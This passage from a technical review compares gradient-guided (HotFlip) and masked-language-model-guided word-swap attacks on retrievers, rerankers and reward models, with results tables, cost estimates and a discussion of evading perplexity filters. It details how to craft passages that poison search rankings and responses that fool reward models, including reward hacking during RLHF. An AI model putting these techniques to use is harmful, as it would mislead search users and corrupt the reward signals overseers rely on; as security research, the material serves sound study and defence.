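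Newer retrievers can be vulnerable even if this version of HotFlip gets weak results. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) used the same estimate in a stronger attack, which they tested on three recent models, Qwen3-Embedding, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella. When the attacker knew the query, the adversarial passage always reached the top ten. When the attacker knew only the subject of the queries, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as older models, and Stella was slightly less vulnerable.

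Li and colleagues also tested passages on retrievers other than the one used to tune them, and most success rates were 0.0%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the attack depends too closely on one model's gradients and because token embeddings differ between models. Su and colleagues found more transfer, up to 38% between two versions of DPR, but again in a collection of only 10,000 passages. Even there, no passages tuned on other retrievers worked against ANCE.

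In a final experiment, the attacker did not know the queries, so Li and colleagues tuned passages towards the average of the documents instead. On both Contriever models, adversarial passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection (about one passage for a collection of 8,674 documents) reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries. The attack barely affected the DPR models and Dragon+.

### How much the gradient adds

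The attacker scores every shortlisted swap anyway, so an attack could also fill the shortlist at random. Su and colleagues compared HotFlip with a random search that differs only in the source of the candidates. Both try 150 tokens at a random position, but HotFlip takes them from the gradient ranking, while the random search draws them at random from the vocabulary. The table also includes approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD), their variant, which spreads the 150 candidates over all positions. The figures are again shares of Natural Questions queries, for one 30-token passage tuned over 2,000 steps.

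| Retriever | Random tokens | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Contriever-ms | 32.5% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 3.7% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| DPR, trained on this dataset | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Random proposals do surprisingly well on Contriever, the weakest retriever. A search using only its output fooled it on 80% of queries, so much of the attack's power there comes from trying many swaps and keeping the ones that work. On ANCE and Contriever-ms, using the gradient roughly doubles the success rate. On the two DPR models, neither search achieves much with one passage.

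The gradient also saves computation. In one of these experiments, random search needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30. Calculating the gradient takes about as much computation as three scorings, by the rule of thumb from the discussion of search computation, so HotFlip reached the same result with less than a twentieth of the computation. The quality of the shortlist should matter even more in Tamber and colleagues' search, which scores only 16 variants of each text.

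AGGD's shortlists are better than HotFlip's because HotFlip takes all 150 candidates from one position, where most of them rank low, and doesn't try the top candidates for the other 29 positions. Su and colleagues compared shortlists for 400 random passages on Contriever. AGGD's shortlist contained the best candidate found by any of the three methods more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

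AGGD is also deterministic, so it makes the same choices whenever it starts from the same passage and queries. HotFlip can stop making progress if it reaches a passage that none of its shortlisted swaps would improve, at any position.

Better shortlists did not always produce a much better attack. AGGD's lead over HotFlip is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on ANCE. On Contriever-ms, for example, AGGD leads by five points, but the standard deviation of its results is almost nine.

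### Where the method breaks down

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, but a swap is rarely small because the new token's embedding may be far from the old one. Over that distance the slope can flatten or reverse, as it did for "coffee" in the worked example.

Scoring the shortlist corrects the order of its tokens but cannot recover a good token that the estimate left out. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore improve the estimate. Their attack makes 50 copies of the text, each with one random token changed, and averages their gradients. The average describes the slope across a neighbourhood of the text instead of at a single point, which suits token swaps because they are large changes rather than small steps. The attack also changes up to 20 positions in each round to make more use of each set of gradients.

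They compared it with the attack of Zhong and colleagues on nine retrievers. Each adversarial passage consisted of a fixed harmful statement followed by 100 tuned tokens, and the attacker knew the query. The older attack's passage ranked first for every query on some retrievers, but for only 33% of queries on E5 and 10% on GTR-T5. On those two, filling the space with copies of the query reached the top ten more often than the older attack. The new attack's passage ranked first for every query on all nine retrievers, so the older attack's low scores came from its own weakness rather than from any robustness in the models.

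Ben-Tov and Sharif trace much of the difference to another problem, which is that HotFlip works on a list of tokens, while a real attacker has to submit text that the retriever splits into tokens again. The second list can differ from the first. Suppose the search places the token "sun" directly before the word piece "light". Written out, the two make "sunlight", and if the vocabulary contains that word as a single token, the retriever will read one token where the search had tuned two. The submitted text can then score far below what the search reported. The new attack converts each candidate to text and back, and discards it if the tokens have changed. The attack's success fell by 5% to 16% when any one of this check, the averaging of gradients or the changes to several positions was left out.

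Even when the tokens survive, they seldom form sentences. HotFlip uses the gradient to rank every token in the vocabulary by its effect on the score, without regard to grammar. After forty swaps, the trees passage that fooled the dense retriever contained "standing as rhythmwave tosit" and "elusive roots handcuffs the beat". The reranker's vocabulary covers many languages, and after 127 swaps its version of the passage mixes English with Chinese words and pieces of Cyrillic. Tamber and colleagues call such texts nonsensical, and a filter for unnatural language could catch many of them.

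The nonsense is still related to the query, which asked whether caffeine is a narcotic. The retriever's version of the passage gained "starbucks", "prescribed", "prison" and "handcuffs", and the reranker's gained a fragment that looks like the end of "marijuana". No reader would mistake either passage for an answer, but the scorers were responding at least partly to words on the right subject, as Contriever did with "rookie" and "bulls".

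Gradients can also mislead HotFlip even when a model is easy to fool. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows this for classifiers whose gradients a developer has deliberately altered. HotFlip changed the original sentiment classifier's prediction with a single swap in 31.7% of cases. On an altered version, it typically wasted the first swap on the first word of the text and needed two swaps to reach a similar share. On another version, it tried function words such as "the" before the words that mattered. If a scorer needs more HotFlip steps after a change in training, it may therefore have become harder to fool, or its gradients may only have become less useful to the attacker. An attack that doesn't use gradients can help distinguish these two cases.

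HotFlip's main practical limitation is that it needs access to the scorer's parameters. This requirement is easier to meet in search than it may seem. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that anyone could download seven of the ten best retrievers on a public leaderboard, and that some search products run on open models. An attacker who knows which open model a product uses can compute its gradients on their own computer.

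To use gradients against a closed model, the attacker needs a substitute model, and the transfer results show that an off-the-shelf retriever usually doesn't work. Wu and colleagues had more success because they trained their substitute to imitate the target model's rankings. Without a substitute, the attacker has to find promising swaps without gradients, either by trying them at random or by using a second model to help find them. Random search can take thirty times as many candidates, according to Su and colleagues' figures.

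## How a masked language model proposes swaps

An attacker without access to the scorer's gradients can use a masked language model (MLM) to find replacement words that fit the sentence, which most randomly drawn words don't. The MLM proposes these words without any information about the scorer.

### Predicting hidden words

An MLM learns by filling in blanks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model predict each one from the surrounding text.

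Write $x_{\setminus i}$ for a text without its token at position $i$. For every token $t$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a number $z_t$ and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(t\mid x_{\setminus i})=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{z_{t'}}}.$$

Training raises the probability of the token that originally stood there.

An MLM predicts a token from the tokens on both sides of it, whereas the language models behind most chatbots use only the tokens to its left. This suits an attacker who wants to change a word in the middle of a finished text. For example, many words could follow "Trees also support local climates by releasing", but most of them don't fit before "into the air".

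BERT's training replaced 80% of the tokens chosen for prediction with a special mask marker, replaced 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues did this because the marker never appears in the ordinary text on which people later use the model. As a result, BERT can also give probabilities for a position where the current word is still visible, and some attacks use this.

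### From probabilities to a swap

In its basic form, the proposal step has four parts:

1. Choose a position $i$ in the text and mask the word there.
2. Run the MLM and read off $p(t\mid x_{\setminus i})$.
3. Shortlist the $K$ most likely words other than the current one.
4. Put each shortlisted word into the text and run the scorer on the result.

If $C_i$ is the shortlist and $x_{i\leftarrow t}$ is the text with $t$ at position $i$, a greedy attack keeps

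$$t^*=\arg\max_{t\in C_i}\ s(q,\,x_{i\leftarrow t}).$$

The probabilities only decide which words enter the shortlist. After that, the scorer alone determines the winner.

In this example, the masked word is "moisture" in the sentence "Trees also support local climates by releasing moisture into the air", and the query is "is caffeine an narcotic". The passage starts with a score of 0.20. The probabilities and scores in the table are invented.

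| Candidate | Probability from the MLM | Score of the passage after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 41% | 0.21 |
| water | 17% | 0.20 |
| pollen | 3% | 0.22 |
| chemicals | 2% | **0.29** |
| smoke | 1% | 0.24 |

The search picks "chemicals", although the MLM assigns "oxygen" about twenty times the probability. "Oxygen" fits the sentence best but does little to connect the passage with a question about drugs.

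The word "caffeine" might have raised the score to 0.45, but an MLM would give it a tiny probability here, so the word never reaches the scorer. HotFlip could propose it because it ranks the whole vocabulary by estimated gain in score.

An MLM can still propose "caffeine" after several swaps, because each swap changes the context for the next one. Once "chemicals" is in the sentence, a word such as "brain" becomes more plausible in place of "air". A few swaps later, the surrounding words may make "caffeine" likely enough for the shortlist. Each new word fits the text at that step, but the final text can differ greatly from the original.

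### BERT-Attack

The best-known early attack of this kind is *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which uses the original BERT to attack text classifiers, including classifiers built by training BERT further on a particular task. It first identifies the words worth changing and then searches for replacements.

To rank the words, the attack masks each one in turn and measures how much the classifier's output for the correct label falls. With $o_y(S)$ for that output on text $S$, the importance of word $w_i$ is

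$$I_{w_i}=o_y(S)-o_y(S_{\setminus w_i}).$$

The attack then goes through the most important words in order. For each one, it takes BERT's top $K$ predictions, removes very common function words ("stop words") and tries the rest. If a replacement changes the classifier's decision, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's output most and moves on to the next word.

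On sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues also use a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT does not separate them from synonyms. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences, so a model trained to fill blanks gives both a high probability.

Rare words take extra steps to replace because BERT splits them into pieces. If a word has $t$ pieces and BERT makes $K$ predictions for each, there are $K^t$ combinations, or 8,000 for three pieces with $K=20$. BERT-Attack joins each combination into a word and keeps the $K$ with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. When Li and colleagues skipped split words, the attack weakened slightly, and the classifier's accuracy on attacked Yelp reviews rose from 5.1% to 7.1%.

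On those reviews, they compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler, which takes synonyms from a fixed set of word vectors, and with an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. The classifier, a version of BERT trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, was right 95.6% of the time before the attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
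| BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Genetic algorithm | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |

BERT-Attack succeeded on about 95% of the reviews that the classifier originally got right, and TextFooler on about 93%. They differed more in how much of the text they changed. In reviews averaging 157 words, BERT-Attack replaced about six words and TextFooler about twenty. BERT-Attack used more than half of its queries to rank the words, which takes one query per word.

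On SNLI, however, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. The attacked sentences averaged eight words. Li and colleagues suggest that contextual replacement works less well on very short texts, where the masked language model has little context.

The order in which BERT-Attack replaced words also mattered. On MNLI, a similar test with more varied sentences, accuracy after the attack was 7.9% when it started with the most important words, 20.2% with a random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least important words. The same language model can therefore seem good or bad at proposing swaps depending on how the search chooses positions.

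Unlikely candidates were occasionally useful. Li and colleagues tested a version that discarded predictions below a probability threshold, using film reviews from IMDB. The threshold saved only 14 of 454 queries per review, and accuracy after the attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%. In a few reviews, the attack apparently succeeded only with a low-probability word, like "chemicals" in the example above.

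The attack doesn't require the proposer and the classifier to be related. With BERT proposing the words, it reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, from 96.0% to 1.1% on Yelp. But the edited texts often didn't fool models other than the one under attack. When Li and colleagues tried edited film reviews on other classifiers, accuracy stayed between 71% and 87%. The search picks words using one model's outputs, so an attack may not transfer even if its words fit the context.

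### Masking the word or leaving it visible

BERT-Attack masks words to measure their importance, but leaves them visible when it uses BERT to generate replacements. Li and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" is masked, "dog" is as good a prediction as any, because nothing in the input shows that the sentence was about cats. Leaving the word visible should produce replacements closer to it in meaning.

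Leaving the text unmasked also saves computation, because one run of BERT gives predictions for every position, whereas masking requires a new run for each word. But the attack then computes all its candidates from the original text. By the time it reaches the sixth word, the five earlier swaps may have changed the context in which the new word has to fit.

BERT's training gives less support to the first reason than one might expect. When the model sees an ordinary word $o$ at a position it has to predict, the word is equally likely to be the untouched original or a random replacement. If it is a random replacement, it carries no information about the original. With $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, the best possible prediction is therefore

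$$p(t\mid o,x_{\setminus i})\ \propto\ p(t\mid x_{\setminus i})\left(\mathbf{1}[t=o]+\frac{1}{|V|}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=o]$ is 1 if $t$ is the visible word and 0 otherwise. Suppose "moisture" has a probability of 12% when masked. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, its probability when visible rises to about 99.98%, and all other words share the remaining 0.02%. Their order, however, stays exactly as it was under masking. "Oxygen" would still come first, and words close in meaning to "moisture" would gain nothing.

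Real models fall short of this ideal. BERT computes its prediction partly from the embedding of the visible word, so it may favour related words anyway. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on lexical substitution for this effect, but they do not compare masked with unmasked proposals in their experiments, so it is unclear from their results how much leaving the word unmasked improves the replacements.

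### Insertions and stricter filters

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead masks the word. It does this in the already edited text, so each proposal takes earlier swaps into account. BERT may still propose a word that fits the grammar but reverses the opinion, such as "bad" for "good" in the paper's example, "the food was good".

To limit such cases, they take BERT's top 50 predictions and discard any with a different part of speech from the original word. They also use a separate model to turn the original and edited sentences into vectors, and require a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between them. "Bad" passes the part-of-speech filter because it and "good" are both adjectives, so the attack relies on the similarity model to catch it.

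BAE can replace words, and it can also insert them by placing a mask next to an existing word, which allows many more edits. On Yelp reviews, replacement alone reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95% to 31%, and replacement followed by insertion at the same position reduced it to 12%. CLARE, a related attack that uses the masked language model RoBERTa, can also merge two neighbouring words into one.

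TextFooler reduced accuracy to 27% in the same test, slightly outperforming BAE's replacements. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this is because the proposer and the classifier both started from BERT. Words that BERT rates as likely in a sentence may not change the classifier's internal representation of it much. But BERT-Attack also used BERT to attack a BERT classifier and still outperformed TextFooler on Yelp, so the shared origin cannot be the whole explanation.

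TextFooler's result is 27% in one study and 6.6% in the other, which may be due to differences in the classifiers and similarity limits. Both studies compare complete attacks, so neither isolates the effect of the proposed swaps.

### The version in the shared search

In the shared search loop, Tamber and colleagues use ModernBERT-large, a successor to BERT with 395 million parameters, as the proposer. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained it on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific writing, hiding 30% of the tokens instead of the 15% used for BERT. It can process up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512, which is enough for a long chatbot response.

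This version drops most of BERT-Attack's safeguards. Tamber and colleagues describe no filter for antonyms, parts of speech or similarity, and the beam search can return to the same position many times, whereas BERT-Attack visits each word at most once. The search also uses far more queries. The 113 swaps in the trees passage took about 29,000 scorings, at up to 256 per step, while BERT-Attack used 273 queries on an average Yelp review. A live search engine might detect or block tens of thousands of requests, so black-box access alone does not make the attack practical everywhere.

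The paper does not specify how the search chooses positions, whether it masks the word at each one, or whether it takes the most likely replacements or samples from the probabilities. It also does not mention whether ModernBERT receives the query along with the passage.

If the search masks a word and samples a replacement, it will often draw the original word again and waste one of its sixteen variants. Taking the most likely words avoids this but gives less variety. If ModernBERT also received the query, its proposals would favour words related to caffeine from the start, and the attack would need fewer steps.

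In one of the printed examples, the attacked passage has the non-word "climators" where the original had "climates". A model choosing whole words would be unlikely to produce it, so the search probably replaces pieces of words one at a time, without BERT-Attack's check on how the pieces combine.

The HotFlip version of the passage for the dense retriever is all in lower case, while the MLM version keeps its capitals. This suggests that HotFlip edits the retriever's own lower-case tokens, while the MLM attack edits ordinary text, which the retriever then splits into tokens. If so, the MLM attack avoids the problem that Ben-Tov and Sharif found in HotFlip, where the retriever reads different tokens from the ones the search tuned.

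The extra computation also depends on the missing details, but parameter counts give a rough estimate. ModernBERT, the proposer, is more than three times the size of the dense retriever, which has 110 million parameters. If ModernBERT runs once for each of the 16 beams, proposing adds about 22% to the computation needed to score 256 variants, close to the estimate for HotFlip's gradients. If every variant needs its own masked position and its own run, proposing takes about 3.6 times as much computation as scoring. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, proposing adds less than 1% in the first case and about 13% in the second.

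### Synonym lists

Attackers can also take replacements from a list of synonyms, which requires neither gradients from the scorer nor a language model. PRADA, Wu and colleagues' attack on search models, uses the gradients of its substitute model to find important words in a document, then replaces them with synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors.

Ordinary word vectors place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" are near each other. An MLM proposes both for the same reason. Counter-fitting uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to move the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms farther apart. A word's nearest neighbours are then mostly words with a similar meaning.

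The weakness of a synonym list is that it offers the same replacements for a word in every sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list may replace "poor" with "broke", which matches a different sense of the word, while an MLM can use the context to propose "terrible". However, an MLM is more likely than a synonym list to replace "good" with "bad".

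Allowing only synonyms also limits the words the search can try. In the trees passage, "moisture" might become "humidity" or "dampness", but none of its synonyms relate to coffee, so a synonym attack would probably struggle to rank that passage first for the caffeine query. However, Wu and colleagues count a rise of one place or more as a success, and small changes in wording may be enough for that.

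Tamber and colleagues mention PRADA's synonyms as an alternative but did not test them. This matters because, as they point out, work on defending search models has focused on synonym attacks. Running counter-fitted synonyms through the same beam search would show how much of the MLM attack's success depends on being able to change the subject of a passage.

An attacker can also combine these methods. The word-level version of HotFlip listed in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* uses the gradient to propose words but accepts only replacements with a similar word vector and the same part of speech as the original word.

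### What an attacker gains from readable text

Besides black-box access, the MLM attack's main advantage is that its output looks more like ordinary language. One attacked passage contains the sentence "Trees ultimately kill surface climators by planting coffee into the brain". The sentence is absurd and "climators" isn't a word, but the subject, verb and object are in the right order. HotFlip's version of the same passage has no recognisable sentences.

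Tamber and colleagues find that MLM-guided swaps tend to produce "much more readable texts" than the other two kinds of edit. They give examples but no ratings or automatic measurements. Garg and Ramakrishnan collected ratings for BAE, though only against TextFooler. Readers found BAE's replacements more natural, rating them 3.9 out of 5 on two of the datasets, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 for TextFooler's.

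Readability matters if someone screens texts before the scorer sees them. The usual automatic screen is a perplexity filter. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, a left-to-right language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If every token had a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity would be 30. The filter rejects texts above a chosen limit.

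Suppose a passage of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 30 and an attacker replaces 40 of them. If the new tokens have a typical probability of 1 in 10,000, as they might after gradient-guided swaps, the perplexity rises to

$$\exp(0.6\ln 30+0.4\ln 10{,}000)\approx306.$$

If an MLM chooses the new tokens and their typical probability is 1 in 200, the perplexity is only about 64. A filter with a limit of 150 could therefore reject the first text and accept the second. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the effect of each swap on the probabilities of its neighbours.

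Zhong and colleagues proposed this defence against their own HotFlip attack. They computed average likelihoods with the language model GPT-2 and found that these easily separated their tuned passages from Wikipedia text. Such passages are easy to detect because nearly every token comes from the gradient search. A long natural section would raise a passage's average likelihood, and both swap attacks on the trees passage leave its first half unchanged. Checking short stretches of text separately would make it harder for natural text to hide the swaps.

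A stricter perplexity limit catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate text. Lists, tables, product codes and informal writing can have high perplexity, and a search engine cannot discard them all. Text with MLM-guided swaps therefore only needs to be as fluent as the least fluent pages the filter accepts.

Texts edited this way could still fail a perplexity filter. The MLM predicts each word from the context on both sides, while the filter's model usually uses only the words that come before it. The search also picks the highest-scoring candidates, which may be the less natural ones on the shortlist, and these choices accumulate over a hundred swaps. In the reward-model example, the edited response contains "check it get's not a Gatham racial Slur", which is easier to read than HotFlip's output but hardly fluent. Tamber and colleagues did not run their attacked texts through a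 perplexity filter, so it is unknown how many would pass.

Attackers can prepare for a filter by rejecting any candidate whose perplexity exceeds a limit during the search. TextAttack lists a genetic-algorithm attack with such a constraint. Adding the constraint to HotFlip would make its output more natural, but it would require an extra language model and leave fewer usable swaps.

RLHF already includes something similar to a perplexity filter. The penalty for drifting from the original model grows when the policy writes text to which the original model assigns low probability, so gibberish needs a much higher reward to offset the penalty. Fluent text with a few unusual word choices receives a smaller penalty. During training, the policy can therefore exploit a reward model's errors on readable text more easily than its errors on nonsense.

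## Success rates and step counts compared

Tamber and colleagues tested HotFlip-guided and MLM-guided swaps with the same search on the same texts. HotFlip-guided swaps needed fewer steps on the dense retriever and the reranker, while MLM-guided swaps needed fewer on the reward model.

### The models and texts

The retriever is a version of E5, a text-embedding model the size of BERT-base. The reranker started as Qwen3-0.6B and the reward model as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both language models that generate text. Tamber and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, then trained each model on its ranking task. The results in this section are for versions without adversarial training.

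The two search test collections, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, contain 43 and 54 queries. With three passages per query, there are 291 attacks on each search model, compared with 300 on the reward model.

The choice of prompts probably makes the reward model look somewhat more robust than it is. Its accuracy on all of RewardBench 2 is only 65.3%, but the attacks use only prompts that every evaluated model ranked correctly. Before the attack, the rejected responses to these prompts probably score further below the chosen one than they would in a random sample.

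### Three scorers, three kinds of edit

Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the mean number of steps in brackets. Rudimentary manipulations (random string edits) serve as a baseline.

| Scorer | HotFlip-guided swaps | MLM-guided swaps | Rudimentary manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) | 99.7% (62.7) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) | 94.2% (122) |
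| Reward model | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 93.3% (97.9) |

All three attacks, including the random one, nearly always succeed within the budget of 512 steps, so the success rates are of little use for deciding which attack is better. HotFlip flipped 12 more passages than the MLM attack on the reranker (285 against 273), but 12 fewer responses on the reward model (286 against 298). The paper gives no error bars for these rates, and the texts come in groups of three that share a query or prompt, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated texts would.

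The step counts differ much more than the success rates. HotFlip needed about half as many steps as the MLM attack on the retriever, but about twice as many on the reward model.

Some of this gap comes from failed attacks, which the reported means probably include as 512 steps each. Without them, the mean on the reward model falls from 93.8 to about 73 steps for HotFlip and from 48.6 to about 45 for the MLM attack, which is still clearly faster but by a smaller margin. The mean for random edits falls from 97.9 to about 68, slightly below HotFlip's.

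The same correction nearly removes the gap on the reranker, where successful attacks took about 52 steps with HotFlip and 60 with the MLM. HotFlip's advantage there therefore comes largely from the few passages that the MLM attack could not flip within the budget.

The printed examples follow the same pattern. The MLM attack needed almost three times as many swaps as HotFlip on the retriever, about the same number on the reranker (128 against 127) and about half as many on the reward model (195 against 371). All these counts are well above the averages, perhaps because the attacks edited only the later part of each text in these examples.

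### Skywork reward models of three sizes

Tamber and colleagues also attacked three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, using the same 100 prompts. Skywork trained them on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, used no adversarial training.

| Skywork model | HotFlip-guided swaps | MLM-guided swaps | Rudimentary manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 86.0% (198) |
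| 3 billion | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 57.3% (347) |
| 8 billion | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 84.0% (215) |

MLM-guided swaps again succeeded more often than HotFlip and took fewer steps on all three models, so the result on the first reward model is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Robustness does not increase with size. The middle model, with 3 billion parameters, resists all three attacks best, and HotFlip takes fewer steps to flip the largest model than the smallest. The middle model is still the hardest to flip when failed attacks are left out, since successful MLM attacks took about 142 steps on it and about 90 on each of the other two. Howe and colleagues likewise found that larger text classifiers were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

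The two smaller models started from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

Training seems to matter more than model size. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model and Tamber and colleagues' own reward model both started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the latter was trained on far less data, including a public Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs. HotFlip needed a mean of 308 steps on the Skywork model and 93.8 on Tamber and colleagues' model, while the MLM attack needed 180 and 48.6. Even the 1-billion-parameter Skywork model was harder to flip than Tamber and colleagues' model.

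One possible reason is that a better-trained reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses further apart, so the attack has a larger gap to close. Another is that each swap changes the model's score less. The paper doesn't report the starting gaps or how much each swap changes the score.

### Why HotFlip loses its lead on reward models

The random edits help locate the reversal. The next table shows their mean step count divided by that of each guided attack, so a value of 2.0 means the guided attack needed half as many steps.

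| Scorer | HotFlip's speed-up over random edits | MLM's speed-up over random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Reranker | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Reward model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The MLM attack is nearly twice as fast as random edits on every scorer except the reranker. HotFlip goes from almost four times as fast on the retriever to no faster on the first reward model. The reversal therefore comes mostly from HotFlip getting worse, and an explanation has to account for that. (Random string edits are not the same as swaps with randomly chosen tokens, so the speed-up is only a rough measure of what the gradient contributes.)

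One possible explanation is that the gradient estimate is less accurate in larger models. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found this kind of weakness in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They looked for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to respond to one kind of text. The feature's activation is a single number that depends on the text, so HotFlip's estimate applies to it as it does to a ranking score.

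Among replacement tokens drawn from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. The gradient also tended to undervalue punctuation and formatting tokens that would have helped.

Cardoso and colleagues then compared a gradient-guided search with one that uses no gradients and extends the prompt with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. The gradient-guided search did better on features in the early layers, but the other search did slightly better in the last ones. A reward model's score is computed after the last layer, so HotFlip could decline in the same way when used to attack a reward model.

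The Skywork results do not fit this explanation well. If size made the estimate worse, HotFlip should fall further behind the MLM attack as the models grow. Instead, it needed 2.1 times as many steps as the MLM attack on the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.7 times as many on the middle one and 1.4 times as many on the largest. Three models are too few for this trend to be conclusive.

Another possible explanation is that reward models give garbled text lower scores. A gradient-guided swap would then have to raise the score enough to offset the damage it does to the sentence, while an MLM-guided swap would do less damage. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the largest in the table. Besides the low scores for random tokens, they found that ordinary responses scrambled by a fixed permutation of the vocabulary averaged −18.15, far below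 the reference answers.

Training later produced gibberish that scored above the references, so the penalty can be overcome. But the high scores may be hard to reach one swap at a time. When Zhang and colleagues truncated gibberish from one of their attacks at different lengths, the first 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above +30. A search that keeps only the best-scoring texts at each step could discard the beginnings of such a sequence long before its score rose. This evidence is only suggestive, because a truncated text is different from a partly edited one.

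One possible reason HotFlip loses its lead over random edits is that reward models penalize unrelated words more than misspellings. A response with a few missing letters still answers the prompt, but it may not if foreign words interrupt its sentences. A general penalty on garbled text would not be enough to explain the result, because random edits garble text too.

HotFlip may also be better suited to attacking search models than reward models. A search model compares a passage with a query, and words on the query's subject raise the score. HotFlip can insert such words anywhere, while the MLM attack is limited to words that fit the context. A reward model scores how well a response handles a request, and there may be no small set of words that raises that score so directly. HotFlip's freedom to choose any token would then help less, which would explain its decline relative to random edits,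 but nobody has tested this.

Some MLM-guided swaps may also improve the rejected response, in which case part of the higher score is deserved.

Tamber and colleagues do not separate these causes, though the shared search loop would make this fairly easy to try. They could replace HotFlip's gradient with one averaged over many altered copies of the text, as Ben-Tov and Sharif do. If a poor estimate is the problem, HotFlip should then match the masked-language-model-guided search on reward models. They could also restrict HotFlip to tokens that a masked language model finds likely, which would show how much garbling hurts its performance.

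Combining the two attacks might work better than either alone. In the experiments of Cardoso and colleagues, the gradient search and the gradient-free search tended to fail on different features. Their method, which mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps that the language model proposes, reached a higher activation than the gradient search on 70.4% of 486 features and a higher activation than the gradient-free search on 84.0%.

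### Steps, tokens and computation

Each step can change more tokens in the MLM-guided attack than in HotFlip, because HotFlip replaces one token at a time, while an MLM-guided swap can replace a whole word, which the scorer may process as several tokens. If MLM-guided swaps changed 1.9 tokens on average, both attacks would change about the same number of tokens on the reward model, and the MLM's lead would disappear. On the retriever, counting tokens instead of steps could only increase HotFlip's lead. The paper does not report how many tokens each attack changed.

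Step counts also don't measure computation. The HotFlip search on the reward model took 24 GPU-hours, or nearly five minutes of GPU time per response, but there is no comparable figure for the MLM search.

The next table roughly estimates total computation from parameter counts. It multiplies the mean step counts by the computation per step, where one unit is the computation needed to score 256 variants. The estimate uses the earlier rule of thumb for backward passes and assumes that all models read texts of the same length. The two MLM columns cover the two ways the search might use ModernBERT.

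| Scorer | HotFlip | MLM, one ModernBERT run per text in the beam | MLM, one ModernBERT run per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 19 | 42 | 156 |
| Reranker | 73 | 91 | 145 |
| Reward model | 111 | 49 | 55 |

The order of the two attacks stays the same in every row. On the retriever, HotFlip's lead could be much larger than it appears from the step counts, because the MLM attack's proposer, ModernBERT, is much larger than the model under attack. On the reward model, the proposer is small compared with the model under attack, and the MLM attack keeps its lead.

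The number of scorings matters more than the amount of computation to an attacker who pays per query or has to avoid notice. At 256 scorings per step, the MLM attack on the reward model uses about 12,000 scorings on average. HotFlip uses about 24,000, but an attacker who has the model's parameters can run them all in private.

The rows also cannot be used to rank the three scorers by robustness, because the success criteria differ. Only the retriever is clearly less robust than the others, since its attacks had to meet by far the hardest requirement and still took the fewest steps. These differences do not affect the reversal, which is between two attacks on the same scorer with the same criterion.

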